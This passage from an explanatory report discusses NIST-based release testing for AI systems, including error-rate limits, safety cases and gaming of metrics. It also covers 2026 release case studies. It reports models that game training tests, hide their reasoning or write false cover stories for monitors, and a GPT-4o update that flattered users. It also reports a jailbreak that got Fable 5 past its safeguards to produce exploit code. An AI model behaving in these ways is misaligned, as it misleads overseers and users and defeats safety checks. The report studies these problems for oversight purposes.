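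A provider may refuse to disclose some of this to protect its intellectual property. The company should record what it asked for and didn't receive, so that a reader doesn't mistake a blank entry for an oversight. For tenants, it can write a shorter version that covers what the chatbot is for and when to call a lawyer instead. A related action, MS-2.8-004, is to test with users whether such instructions are adequate.

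### Whether testing can stand in for explanation

No current method fully explains a large language model, so developers rely mainly on tests of its behaviour. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposes this for high-stakes decisions. In Phillips and colleagues' summary, she argues that people should avoid a model they can't interpret unless they can show that no interpretable model is as accurate. She also disputes the common assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate.

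No interpretable model can hold a conversation about housing law, but the argument can still apply to parts of a product. The tenants' company could calculate deadlines with a short program based on the statute and use the language model only to collect the facts and phrase the reply. Anyone could then check the calculation line by line. The language model might still misread the date on the notice, so the way it collects facts would still need testing.

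People who favour testing can point out that human experts don't meet Rudin's standard either. Phillips and colleagues find that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable, and that having to explain a judgement can make it worse. Patients trust a surgeon with a good record without a faithful account of how the surgeon thinks. But the comparison is limited, because a surgeon's past patients resemble the next one more closely than a benchmark resembles what users will ask a chatbot.

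The main weakness of relying on tests alone is that a model can pass them and still fail in situations they don't cover. Six days after it published the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added the warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Suppose the tenants' chatbot gets every deadline right in a test because it copies the date printed on the landlord's letter. An accurate explanation of its behaviour would show that it will fail whenever the landlord has printed the wrong date, even if no test question includes such a letter. The company could then write a question that does, and it would need to run that test because the explanation is only a hypothesis until a test confirms it.

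Goethals and colleagues cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system and significantly affect them. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A chatbot that only gives advice probably falls outside this rule, but a system that helps decide who receives housing benefit could fall under it. A rejected applicant would then be entitled to an explanation, however well the system had performed in testing.

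## Turning results into a release decision

Suppose a state agency has built an assistant that tells residents whether they qualify for public benefits, such as help with heating bills. Its testers have recorded error rates, what happened when they broke parts of the system, and how people understood the answers. NIST describes the steps that lead up to a release decision, but the agency has to write the rule for deciding from these results whether to release the assistant.

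### From risk tolerance to MANAGE 1.1

The first steps come before any testing. Under GOVERN 1.3, an organisation uses its risk tolerance to decide how much risk management a system needs. In the Playbook, NIST describes a typical method of multiplying the impact of a harm by its likelihood and placing the score on a scale such as red, amber and green. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances. NIST suggests identifying a maximum risk tolerance "above which the system will not be deployed", or above which the organisation will retire it early. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* highlights this as one of two notable recommendations in Map, along with choosing a solution without AI if it would be more trustworthy.

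By the end of the Map function, the agency should know enough to make an initial go or no-go decision, before measuring anything. If the risks are too difficult to map, NIST suggests considering a no-go for that reason alone.

Under MEASURE 2.6, the agency compares the residual risk with its risk tolerance. Under MANAGE 1.1, it then determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. The two answers can differ, because the assistant may do everything the agency built it for and still be a worse choice than hiring more phone staff. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the Playbook, therefore advises weighing the risks against the benefits and asking whether AI is the right solution.

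The AI RMF lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. For risks above the tolerance, the Profile lists only the first three (MG-1.3-001), so an agency that sets a limit of 2% and then accepts 3% is not following this advice. Transferring the risk through insurance might cover the agency's costs without restoring a family's lost benefit.

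### When development should stop

The AI RMF says that when a system poses unacceptable risk, an organisation should safely stop developing and using it until the risks are sufficiently controlled. NIST's examples of unacceptable risk are when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. Stopping safely matters to the agency because shutting down the assistant without notice could leave people with half-finished applications.

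NIST doesn't define "significant", "severe" or "catastrophic", so two organisations could disagree about whether the same test result calls for a halt. In the Profile, NIST words the third example more broadly, as cases where "large-scale risks could occur" (GV-1.3-006). A test result showing a dangerous capability might meet that description, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

The Profile's main action for the release decision is GV-1.3-002, which calls for minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria. The organisation reviews these thresholds as part of its go or no-go process. The Profile also suggests a plan to halt development or deployment (GV-1.3-007) and specific criteria for deactivating a system (MG-2.4-004).

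### Why NIST sets no numerical limits

NIST doesn't say what those thresholds should be, explaining that acceptable risk depends heavily on the context, application and use. A false statement does more damage in an answer about benefits than in a film recommendation. A numerical limit would also mean little without a fixed way to measure it. For example, one OpenAI model's error rate was 1.1% per claim but 7.3% per response. Any figure NIST chose could soon be out of date, and organisations that could easily do better might stop there. Regulators in each sector know more than NIST about the likely consequences, and under the AI RMF, organisations should follow existing sector rules.

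However, leaving the choice open creates serious problems. An agency that has already spent its budget can choose a limit that its system already meets. A buyer learns little when two vendors both say they are within their risk tolerance, because one may allow errors in 1% of answers and the other in 8%.

A deeper problem is that the agency sets the tolerance with its own goals in mind, but residents bear most of the risk from the assistant. A family wrongly told that it doesn't qualify may go without heating, and the agency may never find out. NIST acknowledges that residual risk directly affects users, and in the Profile it suggests asking communities which uses are unacceptable (GV-1.3-004), but neither gives residents a say in setting the tolerance. NIST concedes that where nobody can yet specify a tolerance, a risk management framework may not be "readily applicable".

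A single national limit would be hard to defend, but NIST could ask organisations to publish their own limits, along with their reasons, the test method and the date they set each one. Outsiders could then see whether a limit was lax or had changed after the results came in.

### Fixing the limit before the test

The agency should set its limit before it sees any results, because a team that has just measured 2.4% will find it easy to argue that 2.5% is reasonable. It can derive the limit from its risk tolerance. Suppose its leaders decide that the assistant may cause at most 20 people a month to miss a benefit. They expect 10,000 answers a month and estimate that one false eligibility statement in ten will cost someone a benefit. The limit on answers with a false statement is then

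20 / (10,000 × 0.1) = 2%

The estimate of one in ten is the weakest part of this calculation. If the true figure is one in four, the limit should be 0.8%.

The agency can also check the limit against its current service. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), another article in the EPIC series, lists the Playbook's suggestion to compare an AI system's risks with those of simpler models and with human performance. If phone staff make a false statement in 3% of calls, a limit of 2% would be an improvement. If they do so in 0.5% of calls, the agency would need another reason to accept that limit, such as the system's ability to answer questions at night.

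### Choosing the statistic

The agency also decides in advance to count an answer as an error if it contains at least one false statement about eligibility. Caseworkers check answers to a random sample of real enquiries.

An overall rate can hide a concentration of errors. NIST recommends looking beyond averages for "pockets of failures" that could have serious consequences. Suppose the assistant makes 18 errors in 1,500 answers (1.2%), and nine of them are among the 150 answers about disability benefits. The error rate for that subject is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.2% to 11.0%, so the assistant clearly exceeds the limit there. The agency should list the subjects and groups that need their own limits and sample enough questions for each.

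### Comparing the interval with the limit

The overall rate of 1.2% is below the limit, but the true rate could be higher. Under MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6, the organisation has to demonstrate that a system is valid and safe, so the agency gives the assistant no benefit of the doubt. It compares the limit with the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, which is the upper end for an error rate and the lower end for a success rate. It calculates the interval by Wilson's method:

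| Answers checked | Errors | Observed rate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 18 | 1.2% | 0.8% to 1.9% | Pass |
| 500 | 6 | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.6% | Not shown to meet the limit |

The smaller test doesn't suggest that the assistant is any worse. It leaves too much room for a true rate above 2%.

The size of the test also determines how often the rule will hold back a good system. With 1,500 answers, the assistant passes if it makes at most 19 errors. With 500, it can make only three. Its chance of passing depends on its true error rate as follows:

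| True error rate | 500 answers | 1,500 answers | 3,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 43% | 98% | over 99% |
| 1.2% | 15% | 65% | 92% |
| 2.0% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

In every column, a system right at the limit has little chance of passing. A larger test mainly makes good systems less likely to fail by chance, so developers have a reason to pay for one.

The assistant passed by a narrow margin, and the interval doesn't account for mistakes by the caseworkers. If they miss one false answer in five, the 18 they found imply a true total of 22 or 23, which is too many. The agency should measure how often caseworkers miss errors and correct the result before comparing it with the limit.

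### What to do with an unclear result

If the whole interval is above 2%, the assistant fails. If the interval includes 2%, as it does with six errors in 500, the result is unclear. The rule should state what happens in that case, or the team will be tempted to treat "not shown to be unsafe" as a pass.

The agency could check more answers, but if it keeps adding them and stops as soon as the upper end of the interval falls below 2%, a bad system gets many chances to pass by luck. The agency should decide beforehand how many times it will look at the results, and use a stricter interval each time. An early look can save time, but the stricter interval makes the final test harder to pass. For two looks, at 500 and 1,500 answers, the agency could use 97.5% intervals. The upper end for 18 errors in 1,500 answers is then just over 2%, so the assistant doesn't pass.

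### Requirements for reliability, safety and explainability

The assistant has to meet a requirement for each of the other properties too:

| Property | Requirement | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | At least 90% of questions get the same eligibility answer in all five wordings | 285 of 300 (95%; interval 91.9% to 96.9%) | Yes |
| Safety | When the benefit rules are unavailable, under 1% of conversations end without a referral to a caseworker | 3 of 400 (0.75%; interval 0.3% to 2.2%) | Not shown |
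| Explainability | A panel judges that residents can tell which rule an answer relies on and what to do next | Approved, with a condition | Yes, if the agency meets the condition |

The testers check safety by disconnecting the assistant from its database of rules. The assistant must pass all 400 trials to meet the requirement, because a single failure would put the upper end of the confidence interval for its failure rate at 1.4%, which is over the limit.

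The explainability panel consists of two caseworkers and a welfare adviser, none of whom helped build the assistant. They watch 16 residents read answers and explain what they would do next. Two residents mistake "likely to qualify" for an official decision, so the panel requires a permanent notice on the page saying that it is not one. This review has no calculated pass mark, but it is still a gate because the panel works from written criteria, gives its reasons and can block the release. In MS-4.2-005, NIST suggests verifying that the results of structured feedback like this are used in the go or no-go decision.

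### Separate minimums or a weighted total

The agency could instead combine the results into a total score. The assistant gave correct answers 98.8% of the time, consistent answers 95% of the time and safe referrals 99.25% of the time, for an average of 97.7%. This high average would not show that the highest of the three figures comes from the only test that blocks the release. It would also treat one percentage point of each result as equally valuable, although the percentages have different meanings.

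With separate minimums, strength in one area can't make up for a dangerous weakness in another. This fits the AI RMF, in which NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". In its ARIA pilot, NIST similarly took the highest of the three risk scores.

Minimums make it harder for a good system to pass. If it has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement and the tests are independent, it has a 66% chance of meeting all four, and a 35% chance of meeting ten. The agency can compensate with larger tests, or by setting minimums only for failures that would make it refuse to release the system. Minimums also don't help the agency choose between two versions that both pass. It can use a weighted total for that, provided it calculates the total only for versions that have met every minimum.

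### Wrongful release and wrongful delay

The agency can make the mistake of releasing an assistant that exceeds the limit or of holding back one that is good enough. While the agency waits, residents queue on the phone, and some give up and miss benefits they could have claimed. NIST warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice".

Let R be the cost of a wrongful release, D the cost of a wrongful delay and p the probability that the true error rate is above the limit. Releasing has the lower expected cost if

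p × R < (1 − p) × D

which means that p must be below D / (R + D). If the agency knows nothing else about the assistant, six errors in 500 leave p at about 13%, and 18 in 1,500 leave it at about 1%. If a wrongful release is nine times as costly as a wrongful delay, p has to be below 10%, so only the larger test justifies a release. If it is four times as costly, p has to be below 20%, and both tests do.

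Using the upper end of a 95% interval means requiring p to be below roughly 2.5%, which makes sense if wrongly releasing the system is about 39 times as harmful as wrongly withholding it. Few teams that use this interval have compared the two harms. The agency might choose a wider interval for failures that could leave someone homeless and a narrower one for failures that cause minor confusion.

Releasing a system too early and waiting too long also harm different people. A public agency may be too cautious because a wrongly refused family can appear in the news, while people who gave up on the phone line rarely do. A company that loses revenue with every week of delay has an incentive to release too early.

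### Who signs

Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Testers should be able to reach them directly. In the Playbook, NIST describes structures in which testers are independent of developers and report to a risk management function or to executives. Such structures can help counter groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a project because of what it has already cost.

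NIST also wants go or no-go decisions to be independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests. This is hard to reconcile with GOVERN 2.3, since the executive who signs has often promised a launch date. The agency could require two signatures, one from the executive and one from a risk officer whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch, and let either block the release.

Executives will sometimes want to override the rule. NIST suggests tracking exceptions to policy and documenting go and no-go decisions by accountable parties. A useful record would state the requirement the assistant missed, the reason for releasing it anyway, the person responsible and the date the exception ends. If every release needs an exception, the agency has either set the wrong limits or isn't applying them.

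### Limited and staged release

The agency could release the assistant only for subjects on which it performed well, and send every question about disability benefits to a caseworker. It should confirm the lower error rate on new questions, because dropping the worst subject after seeing the results will usually make the assistant look more accurate on the remaining subjects than it is.

In a staged release, the agency increases the number of users step by step. NIST mentions this approach in MG-1.3-001 but doesn't describe the stages. The agency might begin with its own caseworkers, who can recognise many of the errors, then give the assistant 5% of residents' enquiries, and later all of them. Each stage needs its own test and limit, because otherwise staging only delays the full release.

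Suppose the agency has only the unclear result of six errors in 500. In a pilot covering 5% of enquiries, the assistant would give 500 answers a month. Even an error rate of 2.6% would lead to about 13 false statements and one or two missed benefits a month, well within the tolerance of 20 people. The pilot may therefore be acceptable when a full release isn't. Each resident in the pilot still faces the same risk as in a full release, so caseworkers should check every answer and quickly contact anyone who received a wrong one. After three months, they will have checked 1,500 answers to real enquiries.

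The agency also needs a rule for ending the pilot, and that rule shouldn't simply be the release rule reversed. If the agency waited until the whole interval was above 2%, it wouldn't end the pilot until there were at least 17 errors in 500 answers (3.4%). It could instead pause at ten errors and investigate, so that the burden is again to show that the assistant's error rate is acceptable.

Staged release works only if the organisation can withdraw the system. A developer can switch off a hosted assistant but can't recall copies of model weights it has published.

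### Retesting after a change

A pass applies to the version the agency tested. In the Profile, NIST calls for reassessing a third-party model after fine-tuning it or connecting it to a document search, and for uses the initial testing didn't cover (MG-3.1-003). It also suggests warning systems to detect when people start using a model in a new domain (MP-4.1-008). For example, the agency could track how many residents ask the assistant about immigration.

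The assistant can also become less accurate without any change to its software. If the income limit for heating benefits changes in October, an answer that was right in September may be wrong, so the agency has to update both the assistant and the test's answer key.

Running the full test after every small edit would take a lot of staff time. If a caseworker needs five minutes per answer, checking 1,500 answers takes 125 hours. The agency could run a smaller set of fixed questions after each edit, and repeat the full test after a new model version, after a change in the rules, or whenever the smaller set shows more differences than chance would explain. According to the Playbook suggestions that Winters and Fergusson list, organisations should also document how much they expect performance to vary after an update and how much it actually varies.

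Every version has to meet the original limit, however well it compares with the previous one. If the agency allowed each update to add half a percentage point to the error rate, four updates could raise it from 1.2% to 3.2% without any of them failing.

### Safety cases for properties without a number

The agency can use a safety case to set out its reasons, beyond test scores, for believing that the assistant is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must write them, and NIST recommends drawing on established fields such as transportation and healthcare for AI safety.

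A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The agency's main claim might be that the assistant is safe enough to answer questions about heating and food benefits for six months:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| False eligibility statements are rare | 18 errors in 1,500 answers | Caseworkers may have missed some errors |
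| A false statement rarely costs anyone a benefit | Caseworkers decide every application without seeing the assistant's answer | A discouraged resident may never apply |
| Residents can see what an answer relies on | The panel's report, and a link to the rule in each answer | The linked rule may not be what led the model to its answer |
| Staff will notice if the assistant gets worse | Monthly checks and a rehearsed shutdown | Staff may skip the checks when they are busy |

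The second claim helps compensate for the limits of explainability. Nobody can fully explain why the model wrote a particular sentence, but the agency can argue that the sentence has no effect on the official decision. A reviewer can challenge that argument without statistics, for example by interviewing residents who used the assistant and didn't apply. If many of them were eligible, the second claim fails, and so does the main claim.

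A safety case can give a false sense of rigour, because its writers usually want the system to pass. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe. The agency could reduce this risk by having an independent reviewer write the strongest case against release. It should also reopen its safety case when circumstances change. In MS-2.5-006, NIST recommends reviewing an organisation's original reasons for judging a system safe to deploy, which is much easier with a written record.

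### When the score becomes a target

A release gate gives developers a strong incentive to get the error rate below 2%, and Goodhart's law predicts that the rate will become a poorer measure of safety as a result. NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify measurements, and its Profile lists over-reliance on quantitative metrics among the issues that measurement plans may need to address (MP-1.1-003).

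This can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose the developers try 20 versions of the assistant's instructions, each with a true error rate of 2%. Each version has about a 2% chance of passing, but if the results are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will pass. The assistant's error rate can also fall because it has become less useful. If it answers every question with "You may qualify, please contact the office", it will make no false statements, but it won't help anyone.

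The agency can deal with the first problem by testing only one version on the final questions, which the developers haven't seen. Each final test needs new questions, because the developers can learn something even from a "fail" with no details.

To prevent evasive answers, the agency could also require the assistant to give a definite answer to, for instance, at least 80% of the questions that a caseworker could answer definitely. Developers could try to get around that requirement too, but satisfying two opposing measures is harder without improving the assistant. Interviews with residents could reveal evasions that neither measure detects.

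A fixed limit also puts less pressure on developers to lower the score than a ranking does, because every small gain counts in a ranking. Once the assistant is comfortably below 2%, lowering the score further doesn't improve its chance of release. The temptation to push the score down is greatest near the limit, so a narrow pass deserves a closer look at the individual answers.

Without a target, the agency would still have to decide whether to release the system, and would probably rely on demonstrations and the launch date. Developers can tailor a system to those too, and outsiders would find that much harder to check. A better safeguard is to compare the test score with what happens after release. If the measured error rate keeps falling while caseworkers see just as many residents with wrong information, the score no longer tracks the harm the limit was meant to control, and the agency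 needs a new test.

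## How test results have affected actual releases

Developers rarely explain publicly how a test result changed a release. Anthropic did so several times in 2026, and readers can compare its accounts with those of outside testers.

### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small number of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were to use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic says in the model's system card that it based this decision on tests of hacking skill. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Attackers would also want that ability, so Anthropic gave defenders access first.

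Anthropic had already delayed the model's use inside the company because it saw during training that the model would probably be very capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before giving it to staff widely on 24 February. It wanted assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the April restriction, according to a footnote in the system card. The policy sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and Anthropic had concluded that those risks remained low. Staff restricted the model because of a danger that the thresholds didn't cover, but the policy would also have allowed them to release it to everyone.

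Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos Preview scored near the top of many of the most concrete tests, which limited what those tests could measure. The company therefore relied more on trends and on staff reports, which it calls "inherently subjective". Late in the process, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public but used it heavily inside the company for coding, generating data and other agent work, according to a separate risk report. The restriction made misuse by outsiders less likely, but it did little about harm the model might cause inside the company.

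### What outside reviewers made of the hacking results

In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought Anthropic's claims were "overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves.

A few outsiders could test Claude Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, reports that Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. With only ten attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for that success rate runs from 11% to 60%.

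Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Several commentators reported that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI says this was partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

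The evidence is weaker for the other skill, finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which has been heavily audited, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

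This review broadly supports the restriction. Epoch AI expects that if such skills became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

### The evidence for releasing Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the public version, uses classifiers to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier flags one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told.

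Anthropic argued that these safeguards were now strong enough for general release. Its main concern was a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. It cited these results:

| Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Outsiders paid to find jailbreaks found no universal one in over 1,000 hours | How skilled they were, and what a larger effort would find |
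| Specialist red teams found no universal jailbreak for long agent tasks | The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test |
| In a partner's test, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message hacking requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques | How many requests the partner tried, and whether longer conversations would succeed |
| The safeguards step in during fewer than 5% of sessions | How many of those sessions were harmless |

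Without the number of requests, readers can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate for the third result, even though it sounds the most conclusive. The second result includes its own warning, and Anthropic concedes that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

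Anthropic accepted many false alarms from its safeguards so that it could release a model earlier. It sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8, an older model, and called the safeguards stricter than ideal. Because the older model still answers, a false alarm inconveniences the user less than a refusal would.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, then dropped the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Hidden limits also undermine outside testing, because an evaluator who measured Fable 5's research skills under that policy could have mistaken a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability.

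### A jailbreak that took the models offline

Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Because of this result, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the launch, barring foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

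Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes Anthropic's complaint that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), saw the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on leading AI models.

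Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added no marginal risk because attackers could already get the same result from other models. It tested eight others on the exploit, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself, after the order, and had a strong interest in the result. The comparison also doesn't show that the same technique would have failed on a more dangerous request.

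Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also says that NIST's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day, after almost three weeks without it.

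Neither side had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could learn about it

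If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Governments and developers could use a scale like this to decide when a released model must be withdrawn, provided they also agree on the threshold score.

### An update that OpenAI had to withdraw

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI explained the following month that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable results.

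Users can like flattery, so their approval in the trial was poor evidence that the update was good for them. OpenAI called the decision a mistake and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and other measurements look good.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

By late 2026, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that any available test could justify releasing their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes models far more powerful than the public ones. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies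 to stop training new models.

Their concern is partly about measurement. More capable models are better at gaming the tests that reward them during training, much as agents gamed CAISI's benchmarks. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is right, a clean test record is weaker evidence for these models than for older ones.

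OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

The sources are anonymous and Axios published no test results, so outsiders can't judge how bad the failures were. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, but when they keep one internal because of test results, outsiders may learn nothing about the tests. Published cases therefore can't show how often test results stop a release.

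### Government testing before release

NIST's testing centre has had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 that give it access to major new models before and after release. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power to support the tests.

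Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 added a second route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers to give it access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

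The White House completed the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the tests cover only hacking and that officials had begun to discuss the next steps. CBS News reported in September that the government had not published the framework. In October the Federation pointed out that the order gives no public definition of a covered model, so outsiders can't tell which models the framework applies to.

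None of these arrangements lets the government block a release. A developer can decline to take part or ignore an unfavourable result. The export controls did stop one release, but the government imposed them under a separate legal power, and only after the model was on sale. Developers negotiating over voluntary tests now know the government has that power, which may make the tests less voluntary in practice.

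### Laws, purchasing rules and bank examiners

State laws can give NIST's voluntary guidance some legal force. Under a Texas law in effect since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The company doesn't have to follow NIST, but its test records could help it in court. California requires the largest developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. The California law doesn't set a score that they have to reach in those assessments.

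In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, and to stop using any such system that didn't meet the office's minimum practices unless a senior official granted a waiver. A failed test can keep a system out of an agency, but the vendor may still sell it elsewhere.

Banks face milder pressure. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. It has 16 components, including testing, under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Testing falls under assurance.

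The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank may do under each component. For example, before deployment the bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, and what would lead the bank to suspend it. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is.

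The OCC's supervisory framework contains no testing requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. They also don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI, so a bank could follow NIST's advice on risk tolerance within its existing limits.

Still, banks will probably prepare answers to questions they know examiners may ask. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion article on earlier guidance, notes that the Government Accountability Office found an older document on banks' models to be effectively a rule, although regulators had issued it as guidance. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test and monitor generative AI, whatever the documents are called.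 Much of what NIST suggests recording under Measure would help banks answer.

### Whether following the guidance improves outcomes

These pressures are useful only if organisations that follow the guidance end up with better systems. In a report commissioned by NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) finds no formal or shared way to measure whether standards promote innovation and trust. Lane also finds very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and describes the literature on emerging technologies such as AI as "even more scarce or nonexistent". The report covers documents from standards bodies. The AI RMF is not one of these, but anyone evaluating it would face the same difficulties.

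Lane defines a standard's impact as the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so researchers need a comparison group. Suppose they follow two groups of companies for a year and measure the share of chatbot answers that contain a false statement:

| Companies | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted NIST's guidance | 6% | 3% | −3 points |
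| Did not adopt it | 7% | 5% | −2 points |

The adopters improved by three points, and the other group improved by two without the guidance, perhaps because everyone switched to better models. The estimated effect of the guidance is therefore one point. A company that looked only at its own results would credit the guidance with all three points, and comparing only the final rates would also mislead, because the adopters started out ahead.

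Even this estimate could be wrong, because companies that choose to adopt voluntary guidance may be more careful or better funded, and might have improved faster anyway. Lane recommends comparing groups that differ only because of some outside factor, such as a random draw. For example, a state with money to help 50 of 100 agencies apply the AI RMF could choose the 50 by lottery and compare their error rates with those of the rest.

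Researchers also have to measure the outcome the same way for every company. If they counted the errors that companies report, the guidance might appear to do harm, because companies that test more find more errors. Independent testers would instead have to check a sample of answers from both groups.

Surveys of how many organisations use the AI RMF can't show whether test results affect releases. Lane treats the activities that follow from a standard as separate from their outcomes. An organisation can complete every document that NIST suggests and still release the same system it would have released anyway. Researchers would learn more by asking organisations how often a test led them to delay, limit or cancel a release, and then checking the answers against the organisations' records.

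Evidence supports individual methods, but nobody has established whether voluntary guidance leads organisations to use them and act on the results. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the guidance fails.

### The dispute over voluntary guidance

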